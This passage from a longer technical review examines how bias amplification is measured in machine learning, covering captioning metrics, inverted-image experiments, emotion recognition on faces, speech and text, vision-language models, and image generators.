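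Nair and colleagues' own metric, Directional Bias Amplification in Captioning (DBAC), measures the two directions separately. To measure A→T, an attacker predicts gender from captions with the gendered words removed. To measure T→A, it predicts the objects from captions with the object words removed. DBAC adjusts the attacker's scores for how common the objects and genders are, and divides the difference between the scores for generated and human captions by their sum, as DPA does. It also replaces unusual words in human captions with similar ones that the captioning model uses, such as "chair" for "seat", which preserves more of the captions' meaning.

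To test whether DBAC detects bias in wording, Nair and colleagues selected human captions in which gender and objects were balanced but verbs were not. For instance, the captions might describe men lying on beds more often than women, and women sitting on them more often than men. As the imbalance grew from 30:20 to 45:5, DBAC's measure of bias in the captions rose from 0.64 to 0.89, while the corresponding measures for BiasAmp→ and DPA stayed at 0.50, which indicates no bias. LIC's measure detected a bias but did not rise steadily.

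Nair and colleagues also report that, for gender, DBAC varied 84.5% less than LIC across six encoders trained from scratch and 69.9% less across four pretrained ones. These figures probably exaggerate the improvement, because variation here is the spread of the scores divided by their average. That ratio becomes very large when the average is close to zero, and LIC is a difference that can easily be close to zero.

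DBAC found A→T dampening in all 13 captioning models and T→A amplification in eight. The dampening seems to conflict with LIC, which found amplification in every model Hirota and colleagues tested. DBAC's adjustment for how often captions mention an object may explain the difference. For example, if an attacker guesses gender equally well from human and generated captions, but guitars appear in 3% of the human captions and 2% of the generated ones, the A→T score is (2 − 3) / (2 + 3) = −0.2. A negative score may therefore reflect fewer object mentions rather than more similar descriptions of women and men.

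### Choosing a metric

The table compares these metrics with the measure used in the face experiment, the share of answers beyond one half. "Balanced labels" means each task occurs equally often with each group.

| Metric | What it needs | Works with balanced labels? | Separates A→T from T→A? | Registers dampening? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share beyond one half | Answers to a test with two equally common true classes | Yes, but does not compare groups | No | Yes, if the input share is known |
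| BiasAmp-MALS | Training labels; predicted tasks and groups | No | No | Yes |
| BiasAmp→ | True labels and predictions for the test | No | Yes | Yes |
| Multi→ | The same, for combinations of labels | Yes | Yes | No |
| Leakage amplification | True groups and tasks; predicted tasks; attackers | Yes | No | Yes |
| DPA | True labels and predictions; attackers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LIC | Human and generated captions; true groups; attackers | Yes | No | Yes |
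| DBAC | The same, plus object labels | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An emotion classifier usually predicts a person's emotion and not their gender, so only A→T matters. If the test contains equal numbers of truly happy and truly sad faces, the clearest measure of an overall lean toward one emotion is the amount by which that emotion's share of the predictions exceeds one half. Researchers can use BiasAmp→ for A→T to find out whether the classifier exaggerates a difference between groups, preferably with a separate result for each group and emotion.

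Those separate results are useful even when the labels are balanced and the BiasAmp→ average is zero. If annotators labelled 20% of women and 20% of men as angry, and the classifier gives that label to 15% of women and 25% of men, the two differences show the bias without an attacker. Attackers are more useful when there are many emotions or the classifier returns detailed scores. Leakage amplification or DPA can then serve as an additional check. DPA needs particular care because some emotions are much more common than others in most collections, which creates the same problem as the many rejections in the hiring example.

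When a system describes emotions in words, the meaning of its LIC score depends on which characteristic the attacker guesses. Bakr and colleagues applied LIC to descriptions of paintings, with the attacker guessing emotion instead of gender. An ordinary captioning model scored 1.16 points above the human descriptions, while one given a predicted emotion to express scored 46.53 points above them. The second model was supposed to convey an emotion, so the attacker's success at guessing it is not evidence of bias. A more informative test would have the attacker guess the gender of the person described.

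## Inverted pictures: testing when amplification occurs

Real photographs contain clues that nobody labelled, such as the hairnets, so it is hard to tell how much amplification comes from the pictures and how much from the model. Hall and colleagues avoided this problem by creating the groups themselves. They inverted some pictures, which makes them look like photographic negatives, and left the rest unchanged. They tested whether classifiers exaggerated the link between inversion and what the pictures showed.

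### Setting the link between group and class

The pictures came from Fashion MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of clothing, and from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes. For each experiment, the researchers randomly labelled half the classes positive and half negative, and trained a network to tell positive pictures from negative ones. They averaged the results over 20 such divisions so that the results didn't depend on any single one.

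A number ε, between 0 and 0.5, sets the input bias. Each positive picture is inverted with probability 0.5 − ε and each negative picture with probability 0.5 + ε. At ε = 0, half of each class is inverted, so inversion is unrelated to class, while at ε = 0.5 only the negative pictures are inverted, and all of them are. At ε = 0.3, 20% of positive pictures and 80% of negative ones are inverted. If the classes are equally large, 80% of the normal pictures are then positive, compared with 20% of the inverted ones.

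Pictures are inverted at random within each class, so there are no hidden differences between the inverted and non-inverted groups. The test pictures also have the same make-up as the training pictures. If a classifier's answers differ between the groups by more than the correct labels do, the excess must come from the model and its training. Inversion is also easy to detect. A network trained to recognise it was right for 100% of Fashion MNIST pictures and 96% of CIFAR-100 pictures.

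Hall and colleagues measured A→T amplification with BiasAmp→, treating inversion as the attribute and the positive or negative class as the task. The table shows this metric for three invented classifiers at ε = 0.3.

| What the classifier uses | Normal pictures labelled positive | Inverted pictures labelled positive | Accuracy | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object, without mistakes | 80% | 20% | 100% | 0 |
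| The object, with 10% random mistakes | 74% | 26% | 90% | −0.06 |
| Inversion only | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0.20 |

In the middle row, random mistakes alone dampen the bias. In general, a classifier that ignores inversion has a score of −2ε times its error rate, and one that uses only inversion has a score of 0.5 − ε. A score of zero does not prove that a classifier ignores the groups, because some reliance on inversion may offset the effect of its mistakes.

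### How amplification changes with the input bias

Hall and colleagues found no amplification at ε = 0. Inversion does not help predict the class there, so training does not lead the network to use it. The metric would also average to zero with balanced labels, so this result is not an independent test. At ε = 0.5, the link between inversion and class is already complete, so it cannot get stronger.

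Between these extremes, the networks consistently amplified the bias. On Fashion MNIST, amplification generally grew with ε until the input bias was close to its maximum, even though the highest possible score, 0.5 − ε, shrinks as ε grows. On CIFAR-100, amplification peaked at a lower ε, and at ε = 0.5, where the link is complete and any mistake weakens it, the network dampened the bias. Hall and colleagues think this happened because the network could not always tell whether a CIFAR-100 picture was inverted.

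### Network size, training data and overconfidence

The researchers then varied the size of the CIFAR-100 network, from 8 to 110 layers and from 4 to 64 channels in its first layer. They also varied weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small and so limits how complex a pattern it can fit. In all three experiments, amplification was lowest at an intermediate capacity and higher for networks that were more limited or more flexible.

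Hall and colleagues suggest a different reason for each side of the V. A limited network relies on inversion because it cannot recognise the objects well. A flexible network can recognise both the objects and the inversion, and may use inversion to make its predictions more confident, which training rewards.

Different settings gave the highest accuracy and the least amplification. Accuracy kept rising with depth and width, even where amplification also rose. Accuracy was highest with a weight decay of 0.00019, while amplification was lowest at 0.00052. Tuning a network only for accuracy may therefore leave some avoidable amplification.

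Amplification followed the opposite pattern when the amount of training data varied. The researchers trained networks on between 10% and 100% of the CIFAR-100 training set and found the most amplification at intermediate sizes. Beyond those sizes, more data helped the networks recognise objects, which reduced amplification. With very little data, the networks probably fitted accidental patterns in the few pictures they had and failed to learn the link with inversion. Low amplification in that case is a sign of poor learning, and accuracy was also lowest there.

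This result also complicates the link between amplification and overconfidence. A network is overconfident if, for example, fewer than 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. Hall and colleagues grouped predictions by confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Among flexible networks, overconfidence and amplification rose together, but among limited ones, amplification fell as overconfidence rose. Networks trained on the smallest datasets were the most overconfident, yet they amplified less than those trained on somewhat more data, so overconfidence alone cannot explain the amplification.

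### Easy clues come first

Measurements during training give the clearest evidence about the cause. Hall and colleagues trained 50 networks on CIFAR-100 at ε = 0.3, for 500 passes through the data. Amplification was much stronger early in training and declined as accuracy improved. It rose slightly each time the researchers reduced the size of the training steps, including near the end.

Early on, the networks were accurate for pictures that fitted the pattern, such as normal positive ones, and very inaccurate for those that did not, such as inverted positive ones. These accuracies are close to the "inversion only" row in the table. Using inversion is the quickest way for a network to reduce its errors, because it can be right 80% of the time from inversion alone, but to do better it has to recognise the objects.

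To test this explanation, the researchers swapped the roles, so that the networks had to detect inversion and the objects defined the groups. The networks dampened bias early in training, but the dampening mostly disappeared later. Hall and colleagues think the networks first used inversion alone and later began using the objects too. But the formula for random mistakes shows that a network that never used the objects could produce the same pattern if it made fewer mistakes as training went on.

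Another experiment varied how easy each clue was to see by blending two CIFAR-10 photographs, one showing the class and the other the group. For example, the network might have to recognise an aeroplane behind a faint or a prominent bird. Networks dampened the bias when the group photograph was faint. The score began to rise once that photograph made up more than half of the blend, and became positive when it was prominent enough. The input bias could stay the same, so the difference came from which clue was easier to use.

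In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) show mathematically that when groups differ in size and variability, a model given standard training can tend to learn only the majority's traits at first. They also derive a minimum amount of extra training needed to get past this stage. If gender is easier to recognise in a face than a slight change of expression, emotion classifiers could face the same problem, especially if their training stops early.

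### Why one training run is not enough

A network usually starts training from random settings and sees the examples in a random order, so two runs can produce equally accurate networks that make different mistakes. Training mainly rewards accuracy, so those mistakes can also be distributed differently across groups.

Wang and Russakovsky demonstrated this with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They trained three types of network five times each to predict whether a face was labelled "young" or "big nose", and measured A→T amplification by gender. The three types ranked consistently on a standard accuracy measure, but their amplification scores varied so much between runs that the 95% confidence intervals overlapped, and the researchers could not tell which type was fairer. Five runs were too few to rank the types, which may still have differed in bias.

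Changing the training data had a clearer effect. When the researchers varied the ratio of pictures that fitted the link with gender to those that did not, the differences in amplification were large enough to distinguish from the variation between runs. Wang and Russakovsky also checked 48 fairness papers from leading machine-learning conferences and found that 25 reported a fairness measure without error bars.

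The problem persists in newer models. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognition model with about 2 billion parameters six times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. On test recordings similar to the training data, the six versions' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. For Black speakers in a different collection, the error rates differed by 4.68 points. A confidence interval based on one version was only 1.76 points wide because it accounted for the choice of test recordings but not for randomness in training.

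Ginjala and colleagues also compared the effects of the seed and audio compression. The seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the error gap between ethnic groups, and compression for 8.3%, but for gaps by gender and age, compression mattered more. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech instead of 460 hours reduced the seed's influence but did not remove it. The study measured gaps in error, not amplification, but a claim that one system amplifies bias more than another also requires repeated runs with different seeds.

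### Amplification as a gap in errors

Subramonian and colleagues define amplification by gaps in error, building on *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (Bell and Sagun, 2022). Bell and Sagun train a separate model for each group. The gap in accuracy between these models shows how much harder one group is than the other for that type of model. They then train a joint model on both groups and measure the gap in its accuracy between them. Amplification means that the joint model's gap is larger.

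In Subramonian and colleagues' notation, with errors in place of accuracy, the ratio of the two gaps is:

ADD = |R₂(f) − R₁(f)| / |R₂(f₂) − R₁(f₁)|

Here R₁ and R₂ are the expected errors on groups 1 and 2, f is the joint model, and f₁ and f₂ are the separate models. ADD stands for "amplification of difficulty disparity". A ratio below 1 means dampening. The table gives four invented joint models for groups whose separate models have error rates of 10% and 14%, a gap of 4 points.

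| Joint model | Error, group 1 | Error, group 2 | Gap | ADD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11% | 17% | 6 points | 1.5 |
| B | 6% | 12% | 6 points | 1.5 |
| C | 16% | 10% | 6 points | 1.5 |
| D | 12% | 14% | 2 points | 0.5 |

Models A, B and C all have the same ratio, but A is worse for both groups than separate models would be, B is better for both, and C reverses which group is worse off. The ratio also becomes very large when the separate models have almost equal errors. It is therefore best reported with the four error rates.

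This definition can detect amplification even when the labels are unrelated to the groups, a case in which BiasAmp→ averages out to zero. Bell and Sagun combined pairs of CIFAR-100 classes into artificial tasks with an easy group and a hard group of equal size. ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, multiplied the gap by 1.19 (±0.12), while the much simpler LeNet multiplied it by 0.84 (±0.04). LeNet's smaller gap may not be an advantage, because the simpler networks were inaccurate overall and may have done badly on both groups.

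They found a similar effect with FairFace, a collection of faces that annotators labelled by apparent age and race. They made the racial groups equal in size and matched their ages, then trained ResNet-18 to estimate age. Despite the equal group sizes, accuracy was lowest for faces labelled as black, and in all but one comparison the gap with another group was wider under joint training. For faces labelled as white, the gaps with other groups narrowed. Adding faces labelled as black, so that they outnumbered each other group by about 1.6 to 1, reduced the disadvantage.

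### What a linear theory predicts

Subramonian and colleagues derived formulas for the ratio in a model simple enough to analyse exactly. The model multiplies the input features by a fixed table of random numbers, then learns weights for combining the results into a numerical prediction. The number of learned weights represents the model's size, and a penalty on large weights plays the same role as weight decay. The formulas apply when the numbers of examples, features and weights are all large, and they closely matched simulations.

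The theory predicts that amplification can occur even when the groups are equally large and no misleading clue links group to label. It also predicts that model size can push the ratio in either direction. A model with about as many weights as training examples can only just fit them all, including their noise, which tends to make its predictions unstable. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, half from each group, and more features than examples. Each separate model trains on 5,000 examples, so the separate models reach this point at about 5,000 weights, where their gap peaks and the ratio falls below 1. The joint model trains on all 10,000 and reaches it at about 10,000 weights, where its gap peaks and the ratio is highest. Part of the pattern therefore comes from this difference in the amount of training data.

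Making the model still larger lowers the ratio from its peak, but the ratio stays above 1 if there are more features than examples. This is broadly consistent with Bell and Sagun, who found that widening ResNet-18 reduced its amplification to almost 1.

The predictions about training time fit Bell and Sagun's experiment less well. Subramonian and colleagues represent longer training by a weaker penalty, an approximation that works well for linear models. Early in training, the ratio is close to 1, since models that have barely learned anything make similar predictions whether they are trained jointly or separately. As training continues, models with more weights than examples increasingly amplify the gap, while smaller ones increasingly dampen it. When the numbers of weights and examples are close, the gap is first dampened and then amplified, so there may be a best time to stop training.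 In Bell and Sagun's experiment, however, amplification in ResNet-18 peaked at about 1.2 early in training and then fell to just above 1. They also found that weight decay had almost no effect.

Subramonian and colleagues tested one case of dampening by training a convolutional network to separate low handwritten digits from high ones. The digits were coloured, and the researchers gave wrong training labels to 5% of the red ones and 25% of the green ones. The gap between colours was smaller for one model trained on both colours than for separate models, because the cleaner red labels also helped the joint model read green digits. Noisy labels accompanied a large increase in bias in the face experiment, but here noise that affected one group more than the other led to dampening. The two results do not conflict, since they concern different kinds of bias.

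The linear model leaves out much of what happens in a real network. Its random first step never changes, so it cannot learn which features to extract, whereas Hall and colleagues' networks had to learn this to recognise objects. It predicts numbers instead of classes, so it makes no hard decisions, which accounted for much of the amplification in imSitu. The theory also assumes that features roughly follow bell curves, and does not cover the effects of learning rates or of the nonlinear steps between a network's layers.

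### Evidence from larger models

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Hall and colleagues' full set of tests on a large modern model. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) provides the closest evidence on model size. It tested 194 models that match pictures with text, ranging from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. In one test, the models had to classify a car as an urban or a country type when the background and a nearby object could both be misleading. For example, a country car might appear in a city beside a traffic light. The researchers recorded each model's accuracy on the combination of car type, background and object that it handled worst.

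Model size had a correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on ordinary picture recognition, but only 0.05 with accuracy on the worst combination of cars and clues. The amount of training data was a better predictor of accuracy on that combination, with a correlation of 0.41. When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger one did better in 12 cases and worse in 13. In one series of four models, worst-case accuracy was 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4%, from smallest to largest. Without repeated training runs at each size, it is unclear how much of this variation is due to size rather than chance. The study also does not measure amplification, because the strength of the links between cars and backgrounds in the training data is unknown.

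Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) controlled the input bias in *How I Met Your Bias*, but they studied image generators. They trained a generator on pictures of handwritten digits, 90% of which had the background colour assigned to their digit. The generator turns random noise into a picture over a series of steps. The assigned colours appeared in less than 90% of its pictures when it used few steps, and in more than 90% when it used many. The same trained model could therefore reduce or amplify the bias, depending on the number of steps, which the user chose after training.

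## Emotion recognition trained on real faces and voices

Emotion classifiers intended for practical use learn from many people's photographs, recordings and messages, and the bias in this data is rarely known. Most studies show either that a classifier is less accurate for one group than for another, or that its predictions reproduce a skew in the training data. Neither finding shows that the classifier amplified bias. A rough comparison of labels with predictions for one large collection of faces suggests that a network exaggerated annotators' tendency to see anger in men, but the result for happiness is mixed.

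### How photographs get their emotion labels

In laboratory collections, people typically pose each expression on request, so the label records what they were asked to show. Newer collections consist mainly of pictures from the internet. The pictures in AffectNet, one of the largest, came from searches that combined emotion words with words for gender, age and ethnicity. Annotators examined about 420,000 pictures. *Assessing Demographic Bias Transfer from Dataset to Model* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2022) reports that they gave 291,651 of them one of eight labels, such as happy, angry or neutral. Some smaller collections have several judgements of each picture, ten in FER+ and about 40 in RAF-DB.

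Training data can be biased when some groups appear more often with certain expressions. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2024), in *Less can be more*, used a gender classifier to estimate that women made up 50.5% of AffectNet's training faces, but 28% of the angry ones and 60% of the happy ones. Annotators can also introduce bias if they read the same expression differently on a woman and a man. The 28% figure may reflect both a shortage of pictures of angry women and a reluctance to label women as angry.

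### The same muscles on different faces

To separate the two sources, *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (Chen and Joo, 2021) compared faces that showed the same muscle movements. The program OpenFace detected these movements as action units, a standard code in which happiness combines raised cheeks with raised lip corners, and anger combines a lowered brow with movements of the eyelids and lips.

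In three internet collections, annotators were more likely to label women happy than men. When both smile movements were present, they labeled 86% of women and 78% of men happy in AffectNet, and 91% and 81% in RAF-DB. They were more likely to label men angry, but the size of the gap varied. Among faces with a lowered brow, they labeled 29.5% of men and 6.1% of women angry in RAF-DB, but 14.5% and 12.6% in ExpW, where the difference was not significant. Two laboratory collections showed no significant gaps, but each had only about 1,000 pictures, so moderate gaps could have gone undetected.

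This method depends on the detector's accuracy. OpenFace was about equally accurate for women and men on the smile movements, but equal accuracy does not rule out errors in opposite directions. For the lowered brow, it was 93% accurate for women and 85% for men. Chen and Joo set separate thresholds to equalise these figures at about 86%, which made detection worse for women. *Uncovering the Bias in Facial Expressions* (2020) found that detectors of facial movements did worse on women. Some of the apparent annotation bias may therefore be detector error.

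### People's labels and a network's labels

AffectNet also contains about 540,000 pictures labelled by a network trained on the human labels. Chen and Joo analysed a random sample from each part and described the gender gaps as similar, which would mean the network reproduced the gap in the human labels without amplifying it. The rates they report allow a closer comparison.

| Label and movements detected | People's labels: women, men | Network's labels: women, men | Gap in people's labels (points) | Gap in network's labels (points) |
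|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy, neither smile movement | 12.5%, 8.6% | 23.6%, 15.1% | 3.9 | 8.5 |
| Happy, cheeks only | 25.4%, 25.1% | 51.8%, 43.1% | 0.3 | 8.7 |
| Happy, lip corners only | 72.5%, 60.8% | 87.3%, 81.1% | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| Happy, both movements | 86.0%, 77.8% | 93.4%, 90.7% | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Angry, brow not lowered | 3.6%, 8.3% | 1.9%, 9.5% | 4.7 | 7.6 |
| Angry, brow lowered | 11.2%, 28.7% | 11.8%, 37.4% | 17.5 | 25.6 |

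For happiness, the network widened the gap on faces without pulled-up lip corners and narrowed it on faces with them. The four gaps average about 6 points in both columns, so the network did not clearly amplify the gap overall. It may have relied more on gender when the mouth provided little evidence.

For anger, the gap grew in both rows. It also grew when Chen and Joo divided the faces by any of the other three anger movements, but these results add little independent evidence because they come from the same pictures.

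However, the growth in points may be misleading. About 30% of the pictures that people examined did not receive an emotion label, and Chen and Joo's sample seems to include them. Only about 31% of that sample is labelled happy, compared with 47% of the pictures with emotion labels. Including the unlabelled pictures lowers the human rates for both genders and shrinks the gap between them. If these pictures were spread evenly between the genders, removing them would raise the gap from 17.5 points to about 25, almost the same as the network's.

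Relative shares avoid this problem as long as the extra pictures are equally common among women and men. If each row had equal numbers of women and men, women would receive 30% of people's "angry" labels when the brow was not lowered, but only 17% of the network's. With a lowered brow, they would receive 28% of people's "angry" labels and 24% of the network's. By this measure, the network did amplify the link between men and anger.

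Hard decisions could explain this change, since they favour common labels, and in AffectNet 12.7% of the men's faces are labelled "angry", compared with 4.9% of the women's. But the two parts of AffectNet contain different pictures, which might also explain some of it. Running the network on human-labelled pictures it had not trained on would settle the question.

Another of Chen and Joo's experiments looks more like reproduction of bias than amplification. They trained a network on ExpW and tested it on laboratory photographs in which 36.3% of each gender were happy. The network classified 39.2% of the women and 33.4% of the men as happy, a gap of 5.7 points. The gaps in its training labels ranged from 3.9 to 10.7 points, depending on the facial muscles involved.

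The researchers then changed some training labels so that women and men with the same facial muscle movements were labelled "happy" equally often, and the network's gender gap fell to 0.5 points. This supports the idea that the labels caused the bias, but the new training set was also balanced by gender and muscle movement, so relabelling may not explain the whole reduction. Another method kept the original labels but trained the network to represent faces with the same movements similarly. It reduced the average gap over five runs from 5.9 points to 0.6.

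### Removing women from the angry faces

Researchers can also deliberately skew a dataset by removing pictures. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2022), in *Gender Stereotyping Impact in Facial Expression Recognition*, did this with FER+ and measured recall, the share of faces with a given label that the network labels correctly. After training on balanced data, the network recognised anger in 76% of angry men and 73% of angry women. When all the angry faces in training were men's, it recognised anger in 81% of angry men and only 52% of angry women.

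This result shows that a skew in the data can produce unequal accuracy, but not that the network amplified the skew. All the angry faces in training were men's, so the skew could not grow. In a test with equal numbers of angry women and men, men would make up 61% of the angry faces the network correctly recognised. Measuring amplification of a smaller skew would require both recall and the rate at which the network wrongly labelled other faces as angry.

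In the 2024 study, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues compared two kinds of skew, using 88 training sets drawn from AffectNet. Removing one gender from the whole training set had a small effect, with an average recall gap of 6 or 7 points. Removing one gender only from the angry faces produced a recall gap of 44 or 47 points for anger. The researchers suggest that the network learns a shortcut in the second case. If women appear in training with every expression except anger, the network learns to treat a female face as evidence against anger, which it can't learn from a training set with no women.

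The FER+ study suggested that small skews are harmless, but the AffectNet study found no safe range. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues think AffectNet's larger training sets, with about 117,000 pictures compared with 9,500 for FER+, may explain the difference. They did not test this separately, and the two studies also used different networks.

Balancing the training data across groups does not always reduce bias. In the study of bias transfer, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues measured how far each group's recall fell below that of the best-recognised group, on a scale from 0 to 1. Balancing AffectNet by gender reduced the gender disparity to 0.091, from 0.157 for an unbalanced training set of similar size. Balancing it by race did not reduce the racial disparity, which was 0.297, compared with 0.284 without balancing. The researchers suggest that picture quality or expressions may differ between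 racial groups, in which case equal numbers would not make the groups equally easy to classify.

### Posed expressions and misread smiles

In *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, Khan and Stinson (2025) judged 46.5% of 381 internet pictures from AffectNet and 35.3% of 380 from RAF-DB to be posed. They relied on fallible signs, including recognisable actors, plain backgrounds, and smiles without raised cheeks. The percentages do not estimate the share of posed pictures in the full collections, because the samples contained equal numbers of each emotion and happy faces are much more common in the full collections.

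The same audit tested two classifiers, one trained on each collection, on faces from FairFace. Among faces that the classifiers labelled with a negative emotion, such as anger or sadness, the researchers counted how many were visibly smiling. The share was 23.4% for faces that FairFace's annotators had labelled White, 33% for those labelled Black and 37.7% for those labelled Southeast Asian. For faces labelled Middle Eastern or Latino, the difference from White faces was not significant.

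Khan and Stinson interpret this as a greater tendency to misread the smiles of people who are not white. That may be right, but the shares also depend on how many people in each group were smiling. Suppose a classifier misreads 5% of smiles as negative in two groups and correctly labels 100 negative faces in each. If one group has 600 smiling faces and the other has 900, smiles will make up 30 of the 130 negative labels (23%) in the first group and 45 of the 145 (31%) in the second. A better measure would be the share of each group's smiling faces that received a negative label.

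Both forms measure unequal error. They do not show whether the classifiers exaggerated a bias in their training labels, because the researchers could not check those labels for racial bias. Too few of the sampled training pictures, only 4%, showed people with the darkest skin tones.

### Speech and text

Emotion classifiers trained on speech can also be unequally accurate. In *Emo-bias*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained 96 emotion classifiers on six collections of recordings and compared F1 scores for women and men. In a collection of Mandarin podcasts, scores for happiness were about 29 points higher for women, while scores for neutral speech were about 25 points lower. Across emotions, the gaps correlated with differences in how often women's and men's recordings had each label in the training data. The correlations ranged from 0.35 to 1.00 in acted recordings and from 0.22 to 0.62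 in podcasts.

Part of this correlation may come from the F1 score, which tends to be higher for common labels. A classifier that finds 80% of happy recordings and wrongly labels 10% of the others as happy has an F1 score of 82 if 40% of the recordings are happy, but 73 if only 20% are. If women's recordings are more often happy in the test data too, a classifier that treats both genders identically will score higher for women. The study supports a link between skewed data and unequal performance but does not measure amplification.

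The training method can also change which group a classifier is more accurate for. *Learning More with Less* (2025) reports that a basic classifier of emotion in Urdu speech was right for 74% of female and 54% of male speakers. After additional training that taught the model to distinguish between speakers, it was right for 41% of female and 73% of male speakers, although the emotion data were the same.

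Researchers who study emotion in text must decide whose labels to trust. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected labels for 875 tweets from Los Angeles, some with many features of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and some with few or none. For tweets with many AAVE features, they used only the judgements of African Americans who speak the dialect, since outsiders may mistake friendly teasing for an insult.

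Among tweets without anger by these labels, the widely used classifier SpanEmo falsely detected it in 60% of those in AAVE and 25% of the others. These rates are high partly because the researchers counted an emotion as present whenever SpanEmo's score reached 0.05. GPT-4o mini showed a disparity too, falsely detecting anger 2.8 times as often in AAVE tweets and missing joy in them four times as often.

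The main result is again unequal error. For anger, joy and disgust, the models' predictions agreed more with annotators who did not speak AAVE than with those who did. But the non-speakers saw anger less often than the speakers did, so the models' overprediction of anger did not simply reproduce the rate at which non-speakers saw it. The models may have exaggerated a bias in their training labels, but other people wrote those labels, and Dorn and colleagues did not measure those people's bias.

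Large language models can also read an emotion differently when only the person changes. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) reports tests in which models labelled the same caption with the gender swapped, and found that prompting alone did not meaningfully reduce their bias. *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama 405B, when answering as a physically disabled person, misclassified 26.5% of all emotions as frustration. Such tests show bias in a model's output but do not measure the bias in its input.

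### Vision-language models

Vision-language models learn from pictures paired with text and can describe a face without training specifically in emotion recognition. Their training data contain familiar skews. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) examined a very large collection of web pictures and found that men were over-represented among angry faces and women among happy ones. Automatic classifiers assigned the emotions, so some of that skew may come from the classifiers rather than the pictures.

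In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) fitted a straight line that predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion from how often gender and other concepts occurred together in the data. This is good evidence that bias passes from data to models, but it does not show whether the models reproduce the bias or amplify it, because a line would fit equally well if a model had doubled the strength of every association. The slope of the line would show the difference if the bias in the data and the bias in the model were measured on the same scale.

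Recent tests of these models on faces mostly concern tasks other than emotion:

- *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could tell if two photographs showed the same person. Gemini was right 90.0% of the time on average, but 80.1% of the time for Asian women.
- *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested gender recognition on 2,000 balanced FairFace pictures. When the pictures were cropped tightly around the face, two families of models had gender biases in opposite directions.
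- *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) describes 480 pictures in which the researchers edited only the race and gender of the face. Five models still treated the groups differently when asked about matters such as salary, and the differences varied considerably with the task.

The first two tests measure unequal accuracy, and the third measures differences in output between groups. None measures amplification, and no test of emotion recognition in a vision-language model appears to compare the model's rates with those in its training data. The edited photographs suggest a partial test, in which researchers would keep an expression fixed, change the face's apparent gender, and ask both people and models to label the results. This would show whether a model exaggerates those people's bias, but not whether it exaggerates the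 bias in its training data.

### Feelings and perceived emotions

Emotion labels usually record what observers perceived, so a classifier could match every label and still be wrong about what people felt. Khan and Stinson describe a long dispute over how much faces reveal. The psychologist Paul Ekman proposed that six basic emotions have recognisable expressions in all cultures, while Alan Fridlund argued that expressions are social signals that people adapt to the situation.

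A defender of emotion recognition can reply that perceived emotion is worth predicting in its own right. Someone preparing for a speech may want to know whether an audience will find their face angry, and in that case the audience's perception is the correct answer. Khan and Stinson similarly recommend that developers present the technology as a way to read signals that people intend to send. But an intended signal is different from a perceived one, since an audience can misread a friendly face.

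The reply is sound if developers also specify whose perception they mean. In Dorn and colleagues' study, speakers of AAVE agreed with one another about anger more than the other annotators did (0.71 against 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement), and the two groups saw anger at different rates. A single label for "perceived anger" would hide that difference.

What counts as an error depends on what the classifier is meant to predict. If the target is how AffectNet's annotators see faces, the classifier should reproduce their greater readiness to see anger in men, but amplifying it is an error. If an employer uses the same classifier to decide whether a job applicant is angry, the target is what the applicant feels, and agreement with the annotators is not enough to show that the classifier is right.

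## Image generators and the choice of baseline

A text-to-image generator makes pictures from written prompts. A prompt such as "a financial manager" has no correct answer for the person's gender or race, so whether the generator amplifies a bias depends on the baseline its pictures are compared with.

Glickman and Sharot generated 100 headshots of a financial manager with Stable Diffusion 2.1, a widely used image generator. Thirty observers classified the pictures by apparent race and gender, and each picture was labelled by majority vote. White men appeared in 85 pictures, White women in 11, non-White men in 3 and a non-White woman in 1. According to figures the researchers cite, men make up 44.3% of financial managers in the United States and about half in the United Kingdom. The researchers later showed the pictures to volunteers, whose choices shifted towards White men.

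The pictures misrepresent the workforce, but at least in the United States, they reverse its gender skew rather than amplify it. Women hold a slight majority of financial manager jobs there, while 88% of the pictures show men. The comparison also does not show that the generator's output is more skewed than its training data, because 88% of the financial managers in its training pictures may also have been men.

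### Training captions and prompts

Stable Diffusion learned from LAION, a public collection of web pictures with captions, so researchers can check what it was given. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, did so for 62 occupations, using versions 1.4 and 1.5. For each occupation, they sampled 500 training pictures whose captions named it. They also generated 500 pictures from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". A classifier labelled perceived gender, and the researchers kept only pictures with a single face and a confident label. They calculated:

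Amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures, and T is the percentage in the training pictures. The researchers left out occupations whose skew changed direction, so a reversal like the one for financial managers would not count. For version 1.4, amplification averaged 12.57 percentage points.

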